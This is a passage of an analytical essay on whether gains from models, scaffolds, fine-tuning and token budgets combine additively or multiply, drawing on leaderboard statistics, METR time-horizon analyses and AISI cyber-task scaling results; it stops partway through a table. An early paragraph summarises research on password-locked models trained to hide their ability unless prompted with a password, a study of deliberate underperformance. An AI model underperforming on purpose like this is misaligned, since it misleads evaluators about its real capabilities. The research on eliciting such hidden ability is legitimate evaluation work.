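For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. With five attempts, it solves 97% of tasks. Now suppose training makes it completely consistent, so it always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its first-attempt score rises by 10 points, but its five-attempt score falls by 37 points, to 60%. An evaluator who tested the trained agent with only one attempt, and tested extra attempts only on the untrained agent, would expect both to help. Real training makes agents only somewhat more consistent,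 and Wei and colleagues' shorter training run improved results on new exercises at every number of attempts.

The clearest case of one method replacing another comes from models that researchers deliberately handicapped. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these models without using the password. When the task required a long answer, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test needed a few hundred examples. On most tasks, fine-tuning brought the model close to the level it reached with the password. The password and the fine-tuning release the same ability, so whichever is applied first produces nearly the whole gain, and the other presumably adds almost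 nothing.

Ordinary models aren't locked so neatly. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't help to estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds or large training runs, which can supply information or skills the model never had. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a fine-tuning gain came from releasing an existing ability or teaching a new one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* may help predict whether these gains overlap. Its experiments trained only a tiny number of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the difference between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can store little new knowledge, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability. A good prompt might have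 brought it out too, so in such cases the gains from prompting and fine-tuning are likely to overlap. If the gain appears only after extensive training, a prompt is less likely to produce the same gain, but the benefit of a scaffold could still depend on what the model has learned. To check either prediction, a forecaster can compare the original model's score with its scores after fine-tuning alone, with the better prompt or scaffold alone, and with both.

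## Leaderboards that rate models and scaffolds separately

Public leaderboards rarely contain all the scores needed to compare two improvements alone and together. They do contain hundreds of runs in which different models share a scaffold and different scaffolds share a model. A statistician can use the whole collection at once by fitting an additive equation,

ability = model term + scaffold term

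and measuring how far the actual runs depart from it. Researchers who did this in 2026 reached very different conclusions. On one leaderboard, the model accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the differences in ability. On another, scaffolds seem to matter at least as much as models.

### From votes to randomised components

For two agents that each consist of a model, a framework and tools, the extended Bradley–Terry model of Angelopoulos and colleagues becomes:

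log-odds that B beats A = (model B − model A) + (framework B − framework A) + (tools B − tools A)

The 2024 version of Agent Arena used logistic regression on users' votes to estimate a separate term for each model, framework and tool. *A Platform for Evaluating and Comparing LLM Agents*, by Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that summarises earnings reports, with GPT-4o as its model, LangChain as its framework and a PDF reader as its tool. The site also ranked whole agents.

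Votes can't always be used to separate a model's contribution from its framework's. Suppose a model and a framework only ever appear together, and the votes imply that their coefficients sum to 1. The predictions would be the same whether the model's coefficient was 1 and the framework's 0, or the reverse. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for large coefficients, partly to get a single answer. The usual penalty, based on squares, would set both coefficients to 0.5, but the votes provide no evidence for an even split.

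In 2026, Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, launched an agent leaderboard that assigns components to sessions at random and records what happens, instead of asking for votes between two agents. The first version used five signals, including whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised more than they complained, and whether the agent tried to call tools that don't exist. A model's effect on each signal is the average difference in that signal between sessions that used the model and sessions that used one drawn at random.

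Random assignment prevents a harness from getting credit for the strong models its developers chose. The method also doesn't assume that components' effects add up, but an average effect can hide an interaction. If a harness raises the success rate by 10 percentage points with one model and lowers it by 10 with another, and each model gets half the sessions, its average effect is zero. Arena could detect this by reporting each combination of model and harness separately. But at launch it rated only orchestrators, the main models that decide which tools to call, so it had no harness effects to report.

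### One term for the model and one for the scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted the additive equation to records of which tasks each agent solved:

log-odds of success = model term + scaffold term − task difficulty

Few combinations of model and scaffold appear on more than one leaderboard, but many individual models and scaffolds do. Rating the two separately therefore lets the researchers put four coding benchmarks on a common scale. The researchers can also predict how a combination that nobody has run would perform, as long as the model and the scaffold have each appeared elsewhere.

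To test this, Ge and colleagues hid some agents' results and predicted which tasks those agents would solve. They measured accuracy as the chance that a solved task gets a higher predicted probability than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive equation scored 0.930. Predictions based only on each task's average success rate scored 0.852, and an equation fitted with the hidden results included scored 0.949.

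Ge and colleagues also compared their model terms with results from a single scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal, has results for many models in the scaffold Terminus 2. They estimated each model's ability from those runs alone and compared it with the model term from all the data, which covered 38 models in 112 combinations. The correlation was 0.974.

The researchers themselves point out that this result is less impressive than it looks. The average model was run with only about three scaffolds, one of them Terminus 2, so the data were a weak test of the additive equation. The Terminus 2 runs also contributed to both sets of estimates.

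Another of their tests shows that this kind of prediction depends little on additivity. They replaced the sum of the model and scaffold terms with other rules and predicted hidden results on SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939, while taking the larger of the two terms, or the smaller, scored 0.937. The rules have very different consequences, since if ability is the larger term, a slightly better scaffold adds nothing to a model whose own term is higher. The scores are close because most of the predictive power comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

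The scaffold terms are also much less certain than the model terms, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. Ge and colleagues found that a scaffold tends to get a high rating if its only appearance is with a strong model. Claude Code ranks 65th, with a term of −0.71. That rating reflects its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only one of the four benchmarks that includes it, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. The additive equation applies the same penalty to every other model used with Claude Code. Ge and colleagues warn that separate terms may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

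### A term for the particular pair

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added the term needed to test additivity:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

The pair term is whatever remains of a run's ability after subtracting its model and scaffold terms. If gains from scaffolds were exactly additive and every run were perfectly repeatable, all the pair terms would be zero. Bulut treats the terms of each kind as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. The total variance in ability then splits into three shares:

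| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs that name a single model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs in the connected core | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs in the connected core | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. When a company submits its own undisclosed model in its own scaffold, a high score could come from either, so the estimated split between them depends on the equation's assumptions about how widely the terms vary.

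Bulut therefore repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until none remained. In the resulting connected core, the scaffold's share fell to 14%, but with only ten models and ten scaffolds, the plausible range was 2% to 39%.

Dropping the model-scaffold pair term made the fit much worse on both benchmarks, so model and scaffold effects are not strictly additive. In the SWE-bench core, dropping the scaffold term made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Some combinations there clearly do better or worse than expected from the model alone, but there is little evidence that any scaffold is better across models. Terminal-Bench has more crossed runs, and the model, scaffold and pair terms were all significant in its core.

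Errors in a leaderboard's data can look like interactions. Two runs on SWE-bench Verified had damaged result files. One file marked every task as failed, although the run had reported a score of 69.6%. Including both files would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Bulut could check only the 41 runs that reported a score alongside their task results.

### A small share of ability, a larger share of a scaffold's gain

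The pair share is only 4% because it is a share of all the differences between agents, most of which come from comparing strong models with weak ones. For someone who keeps the same model and changes the scaffold, only the scaffold and pair terms matter. On Terminal-Bench, their variances are 0.22 and 0.10, so the pair term accounts for 31% of the variation between scaffolds for a given model. In the SWE-bench core, it accounts for 27%. Similarly, in the experiment with 32 combinations of scaffold parts, one large effect made the additive formula look more accurate than it was for the remaining choices.

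If the terms follow normal distributions, as the equation assumes, these variances also imply that a change of scaffold should help one model and hurt another in about a quarter of random choices of two scaffolds and two models. The order of two models should reverse between scaffolds only about 10% of the time, because model terms vary much more. In the SWE-bench core, Bulut found that 2 of 15 such comparisons reversed, both with small gaps.

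Some of the pair variance comes from differences between runs with the same labels rather than from interaction. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Lius who ran the scaffold experiments) describes three submissions to the same leaderboard that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. EPAM had presumably improved its scaffold between some of the submissions, but an equation that includes only the names of the model and scaffold can't separate improvement from luck.

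This affects the best-known reversal in the data. Averaged over submissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in EPAM's scaffold, solving 53% of tasks, but GPT-4o solved only 26% there, compared with 38–39% in two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Liu and colleagues found a highly significant interaction between EPAM and Agentless. However, EPAM's average lead over Agentless with Claude is fewer than 20 tasks. Its weakest submission would have trailed Agentless with both models, so the interaction could partly reflect different versions of EPAM's scaffold.

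Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions, and six remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They also fitted an additive formula to the scores of 20 combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. That result is only limited support for additivity because the formula uses 16 free parameters to fit 20 scores, which leaves four degrees of freedom to test it. In such a sparse table, an additive formula can easily explain most of the variance even when some interactions are significant.

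### Predicting combinations that nobody has run

Bulut also tested the equation by hiding runs and predicting their success rates from the names of the model and scaffold. The table gives the average error when both had appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it covers only combinations that were entirely new:

| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 102 runs |
|---|---|---|
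| average of all runs | 19.3 percentage points | 18.4 |
| model's average + scaffold's average − overall average | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Bulut's equation | 7.4 | 4.1 |

The equation's predictions are off by 4 to 7 points, which is accurate enough to be useful. Averaging the same model's other runs, whatever their scaffold, is equally accurate on SWE-bench Verified and only slightly less accurate on Terminal-Bench. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which model was run, so these predictions only weakly support the claim that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model.

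The second row is an unfair test of whether gains add in log-odds or in percentage points, because the percentage-point rule uses raw averages, which depend on which models and scaffolds appeared together. Suppose the overall average is 50% and a scaffold that adds nothing has been used only with models that score 70%. For another model that scores 70%, the rule predicts 70 + 70 − 50 = 90% instead of 70%, because it counts the strength of the models twice. A fair test would fit model and scaffold terms jointly on both scales.

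In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, predictions for new combinations were off by about 5 percentage points when the pair term had a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds units, and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. Testing more combinations reduced the error, but testing more tasks helped little. In real data, the standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.6, nearer the end of the range where errors were smaller.

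The model terms were more robust than the scaffold terms. Bulut repeated Ge and colleagues' comparison with Terminus 2, but removed all the Terminus 2 runs before estimating the model terms. For the 25 models with results in both Terminus 2 and other scaffolds, the correlation was still 0.95. A model that does well in other scaffolds will therefore usually do well in Terminus 2 too.

### A leaderboard on which scaffolds seem to matter more

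The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on benchmarks ranging from web browsing to scientific programming. For most benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models and concluded that, at equal price, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did.

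They first predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost of running the agent. This regression explained 52% of the variance, adjusted for the number of terms. They then added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the fit more. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

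Suppose a large model costs ten times as much to run as a small one and solves more tasks. A regression that controls for cost can attribute some of that advantage to cost rather than to the model. The same applies to a scaffold that does well by generating many answers. The resulting estimates are relevant to a buyer with a fixed budget, but they don't measure how much ability comes from the model when cost is no constraint.

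This regression also favors scaffolds because of how HAL uses them. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each one's term only has to fit that benchmark, while a model has one term for all the benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, its term has to be a compromise.

Cost can't be the whole explanation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 HAL runs without controlling for cost. Their equation resembles Bulut's but adds terms for how models and scaffolds vary across tasks and benchmarks. Across all nine benchmarks, they couldn't tell whether model terms or scaffold terms varied more, with a probability of about 50% for each. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds vary are rough.

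### Why the shares differ

A variance share depends on which models and scaffolds happen to be in the data, and this alone could reverse the answer. Take Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench and suppose that the models were closer together in ability, while every scaffold and pair term stayed the same:

| Spread of the model terms | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
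| as estimated | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| half as wide | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| a quarter as wide | 32% | 47% | 21% |

In the bottom row, scaffolds matter more than models, although changing a scaffold has the same effect as before. The SWE-bench Verified data cover almost three years, and their runs solved from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks. Hardy and colleagues warn that HAL's frontier models may be closer in performance, which would lower the model's share there.

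Liu and colleagues found that for a typical model that appeared in several scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between its best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. For a typical scaffold with several models, the gap was 12.0. This makes scaffolds look slightly more important than models, even though the model's share in Bulut's core is 81% on the same leaderboard. The range of models probably explains this difference too. Teams presumably try their scaffold with models from about the same period, so comparisons within one scaffold leave out most of the progress between generations.

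The choice of scaffolds matters as much as the choice of models. The Exgentic study compared five general-purpose agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to each benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the design did, although the design still mattered for a given model. HAL's specialised scaffolds can differ more from its general one, because their developers built them for specific tasks.

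Rodionov's own experiments show that a specialised scaffold can help a model without giving it new information. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, an agent with controls designed for the benchmark beat a general one that had the same information about the games. Letting a script restart lost games, as the agent's instructions already described, closed about 34% to 60% of the gap. A comparison limited to general-purpose scaffolds would miss such gains.

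A scaffold can rank very differently on different benchmarks. Claude Code has one of the lowest terms in Ge and colleagues' ratings, but Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well with it on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. A single fixed term for Claude Code would therefore be wrong on at least one of the two leaderboards. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained its models and scaffold to suit each other, though they can't show this from the data. The two leaderboards also compare Claude Code with different scaffolds.

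The model and scaffold terms for SWE-bench Verified aren't causal estimates, because teams submit their own runs and choose their models and scaffolds together. A team with a strong new model may also be better at building scaffolds, or may spend more time adjusting the scaffold to that model. An experiment can avoid this by running every model with every scaffold, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes for a set of scientific tasks.

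### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If scaffold gains were additive in log-odds, changing the scaffold would shift every model's log-odds by the same amount and keep the models in the same order. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues compared the models' order in HAL's general scaffold with their order in another scaffold, HF Open Deep Research. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, 0 if half the pairs reverse, and −1 if every pair reverses. It was 0.17, which means only about 58% of pairs kept their order.

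This is a reason for caution when reading HAL's model rankings, but the estimate is imprecise. Hardy and colleagues count 13 models with GAIA results in both scaffolds. Two unrelated rankings of 13 models would usually give a τ between −0.4 and 0.4, so a value of 0.17 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Models with similar scores can also change places by chance. The controlled experiment on GAIA gives better evidence that gains from scaffolds differ between models, because it repeated each question.

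The scaffold's effect on model rankings varies across other benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of research programming problems, models ranked in largely the same order in different scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, their ranking in Claude Code was negatively correlated with their ranking in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues measure this with what they call inter-scaffold reliability, which is close to the correlation between models' abilities in two randomly chosen scaffolds. With many tasks, it is roughly:

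model variance / (model variance + pair variance)

Their estimates range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Bulut's variances would give 0.96 for Terminal-Bench and 0.94 for the SWE-bench core. The 0.15 estimate implies a pair variance between five and six times the model variance, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577.

CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable rankings in one analysis and a negative correlation in the other, probably because HAL's Claude Code runs used Claude models. The negative correlation would then come from a few related models with similar abilities, while Hardy and colleagues' estimate draws on 34 models. A scaffold can easily reorder a few similar models without changing the order of models whose abilities differ more.

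Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, which seems to contradict the GAIA result. The study used eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether agents' results on a small set of tasks could predict their rankings on the full benchmark. For agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the predicted rankings remained accurate, but the predicted scores became less accurate.

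However, Ndzomga ranked whole agents, each with its own scaffold. Those rankings can be stable even if every model would change rank in a different scaffold. On HAL, Hardy and colleagues found that the rankings' reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which agent to use as it stands can therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a new scaffold.

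More tasks hardly help with the second problem. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks make the score for each combination more precise, but they don't show how the models would do in untested scaffolds.

### From the average scaffold to the best one

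An additive equation that predicts well on average can still be badly wrong about one combination. On Terminal-Bench, the pair terms have a standard deviation of 0.31 units of log-odds, or 54 Elo points, so the additive forecast should be off by more than 108 points for about one combination in twenty. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding figure is about 184 points, which is enough to turn an expected success rate of 50% into 26% or 74%.

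People who want the strongest possible agent will also search for a good scaffold. Suppose someone tries ten scaffolds with the same model, and scaffold and pair terms vary as they do on Terminal-Bench. The scaffold with the highest general rating would beat the average scaffold by about 125 Elo points. The best scaffold for that particular model would beat it by about 151. Most of the advantage comes from using a good scaffold at all, and finding the best match adds another 26 points. (Part of the pair variance is noise, so the true benefit of matching is probably smaller.)

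Briefly testing the chosen combination is more reliable than adding its model and scaffold ratings. Bulut used held-out runs to simulate short tests that matched each new task to the agent's ability, as estimated from the previous tasks. After 25 tasks, the estimated success rate differed from the full result by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The raw success rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points, about the same error as the additive forecast had for new combinations on SWE-bench Verified.

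## Whether gains multiply on the time-horizon scale

Leaderboard equations add gains, but gains on METR's time-horizon scale are multiples, so the simplest forecast for two improvements is to multiply their gains. If a scaffold doubles a model's horizon and fine-tuning triples it, the two together should multiply it by six.

### Task length as an opponent's rating

METR fits a curve to each agent's results. With h for the agent's horizon and t for the length of a task, both in human working time, the chance of success is:

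P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The slope β is the amount of log-odds an agent loses each time the task doubles in length. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 here is 0.87 there.)

This is an Elo-type scale with tasks as the opponents. At β = 0.6, doubling a task's length raises its rating by 0.6 × 174 = 104 Elo points. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Real slopes are close to 0.6. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.57.

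Since the formula uses the logarithm of h, gains that add in Elo points multiply the horizon. Suppose a scaffold adds 130 points and fine-tuning adds 170. At β = 0.6, the scaffold alone multiplies the horizon by 2.4 and fine-tuning alone by 3.1, so the forecast for the two together is a factor of 7.4. If the combined system gains only 250 points instead of 300, as in the earlier example of a full system rated 1250, its horizon grows by a factor of 5.3, which is more than a quarter below the forecast.

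### Improvements that change the slope

This conversion works only if β stays the same. The length of task at which an agent succeeds with probability p is:

log₂(p-horizon) = log₂ h − logit(p) / β

At 50% the last term is zero and the slope doesn't matter. At any other success rate, an improvement that changes β is worth a different multiple. Here are three possible improvements to an agent with a two-hour horizon:

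| Version | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 10 hours |
| Longer horizon, same slope | 0.6 | 4 hours | 48 minutes | 20 hours |
| Same horizon, steeper slope | 0.9 | 2 hours | 41 minutes | 6 hours |
| Longer horizon, flatter slope | 0.4 | 4 hours | 22 minutes | 44 hours |

Steepening the slope leaves the 50% horizon unchanged, multiplies the 80% horizon by 1.7, and shortens the 20% horizon. β resembles the consistency number in Bertrand and colleagues' two-number rating, because that number makes a gain depend on the opponent. The improvement that flattens the slope doubles the 50% horizon but slightly shortens the 80% horizon, so two evaluators using different success thresholds could disagree about whether it helped.

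Whether gains multiply also depends on the success rate. An improvement that lengthens h and one that steepens the slope multiply at every success rate. But suppose two improvements each raise the slope by half, together taking it from 0.6 to 1.35. Each alone multiplies the 80% horizon by 1.7, so the pair would multiply it by 2.9 if the gains multiplied. The formula gives 2.4. Neither improvement changes the 50% horizon.

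Some of these effects come from the curve fitting rather than the agent. In March 2026 METR tested what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. A scaffold that only removed careless mistakes on short tasks could therefore appear to shorten the 50% horizon by a quarter.

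Of the curves METR tried in the same analysis, the one that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope, any gain multiplies the time horizon by the same factor at every success rate. The shared slope's better predictions also suggest that many apparent differences in slope between models are noise, though a particular scaffold could still change the slope.

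### Equal multiples that are unequal steps

Even with a shared slope, the formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

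Suppose that between 2 and 32 minutes, each doubling of task length adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. An improvement that would double the horizon elsewhere on the scale would then take an agent from 2 minutes to 32. A developer who measured two such improvements separately on that agent would find that each multiplies the horizon by 16, and would forecast a horizon of over eight hours with both combined. But the second improvement would only double the horizon, to 64 minutes, even though the gains add in log-odds.

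Nguyen and Fithian suggest reporting each model's ability in log-odds when the time scale is in doubt. After rescaling, these abilities almost match METR's published horizons, more closely than the horizons from their own improved curve do. METR's straight-line formula may therefore measure ability reasonably well even where it measures time poorly, and a measure of ability is more useful for asking whether gains add. The flat stretch matters less for current models, whose horizons are far beyond it, but nobody knows whether there is another among tasks that take several days.

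### METR's comparison of scaffolds

In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial coding scaffolds lengthen a model's time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, each built by the model's developer for that model family. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe, in which an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate those actions.

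METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew tasks and attempts at random from its results and refitted both horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

A share of 50.7% means the best estimate of the difference is close to zero, but the true difference could still be sizeable. METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the errors for two scaffolds were independent and this wide, the ratio of their horizons would be uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. But both scaffolds face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, which is a guess, the factor falls to about 2.1.

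The comparison is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain from Claude Code. It can't exclude a gain of 50%, or about 60 Elo points, which would count as a large improvement in most of the experiments on scaffolds. For GPT-5, if the error bars are a factor of two and the correlation is the same, Codex's horizon would be about 80% of Triframe's, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.2 times, so a doubling looks unlikely.

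METR also checked some simpler explanations. It rescored Codex and Claude Code runs that had failed only because of stray spaces or line breaks. Claude Code's results were still rising when its tokens ran out, so METR raised the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. The transcripts suggest the products suit a different kind of work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes finished its to-do list even after the plan had stopped making sense.

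The most interesting result on additivity comes from preliminary runs described in a footnote. They suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If that is right, the better scaffold depends on the model, even though both scaffolds are general and METR had tuned neither for a particular model family. But an estimate of this interaction combines the errors of four horizons. On the assumptions above, METR could detect an interaction reliably only if the ratio between the two scaffolds' horizons differed between the models by a factor of about 2.4 or more.

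An earlier result is weak evidence that scaffolds can matter that much. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold, but less than one hour in Codex. METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. METR suspected that Codex was designed for slightly different workflows from those METR's tasks need.

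### Ratios are more precise than horizons

Testing whether gains multiply requires only the ratios between horizons, and many errors cancel out of a ratio because they change the horizons of both versions of a system by the same proportion. For example, METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised that model's horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, but it raised GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two didn't change.

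Errors in the human times partly cancel too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's published data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of the horizons, which depends on ratios, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

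Other errors don't cancel. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from four machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this type of problem, so targeted preparation may not be the cause. But if a scaffold helped with the same four tasks, the published horizon would suggest a much larger general gain than the private tasks would.

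Noise in the task lengths also biases results at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times are too high. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that expert guesses, which it uses when it has no valid timing, are noisier. One correction for this bias lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

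This bias could look like an interaction between improvements. Suppose an evaluator measures two improvements separately on a mid-range system, where the bias is small, and then measures the combination near the top of the range, where it is large. If the bias inflated the combined horizon by half, the combined gain would appear to be 1.5 times the product of the separate gains, even if the gains multiply exactly. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be, since adding a similar amount of noise in simulations sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

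### Token budgets and newer models

Computation at run time has produced much larger changes in measured horizons than scaffolds have. The clearest data come from cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes how horizons for 80% success change when agents may use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports a similar test by Lyptus Research at 50% success. METR's check with Claude Code is the exception:

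| Test | Increase in tokens | Horizon before and after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 20 times | about 40 minutes to about 4 hours | 6 |
| AISI, frontier models | 20 times | about 2 hours to about 14 hours | 7 |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 times | 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours | 3.4 |
| METR, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 4 times | barely changed | about 1 |

The difference may come from the starting budget, since METR began at 8 million tokens, or from the tasks. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds, and that it made little difference on a set of health questions. But agents can also check much of their work on METR's coding tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still gained only modestly from tokens beyond 5 million. By contrast, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI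 cyber tasks* (2026) reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human takes to do it, or a little more slowly, so a token limit shortens horizons by cutting off the longest tasks first. If tokens were the only obstacle, raising the limit 20-fold should lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon grew only 6- or 7-fold, so other causes of failure must become more important as the limit rises.

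AISI also reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, this means that the gains from newer models and extra tokens more than multiply. A series of model upgrades that multiplied the horizon by 4 at the smaller budget would multiply it by 4^1.6, or about 9, at the larger one.

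AISI's figures for particular horizons show a weaker effect. Starting from the recent model's 40 minutes, the bigger budget multiplies the horizon by 6, and moving to the frontier model at the small budget multiplies it by 3. If the gains simply multiplied, the two together would give 12 hours, and AISI's estimate is about 14. The gap between the models grows from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio between their horizons rises only from 3 to about 3.5. These numbers are rounded, and 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May 2026. The steeper trend is therefore better evidence of an interaction than these figures, though it also relies on a small number of models.

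The benefit of a larger token budget may also depend on the scaffold. AISI gave its agents a tool that compresses their history so that a long run fits into the model's limited memory. Without such a tool, tokens beyond that limit would presumably help much less. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model, although the models it compared used the same type of scaffold.

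### A constant rate of failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but gives no reason for it. A simpler model does. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the work, where a minute means a minute of human time. With a failure rate r, the chance of getting through a task of length t is:

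P = e^(−rt)

The horizon is then ln 2 / r, or 0.693 / r. It works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the web version of the paper, Ord says one reason to expect this is that a task may consist of many steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt.

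If an agent has several independent causes of failure, their rates add. Suppose planning mistakes end attempts at a rate of 0.3 per hour and tool errors at 0.1 per hour. A better planner cuts the planning rate to 0.1, and a better tool interface cuts the tool rate to 0.02:

| Version | Total failure rate per hour | Horizon | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
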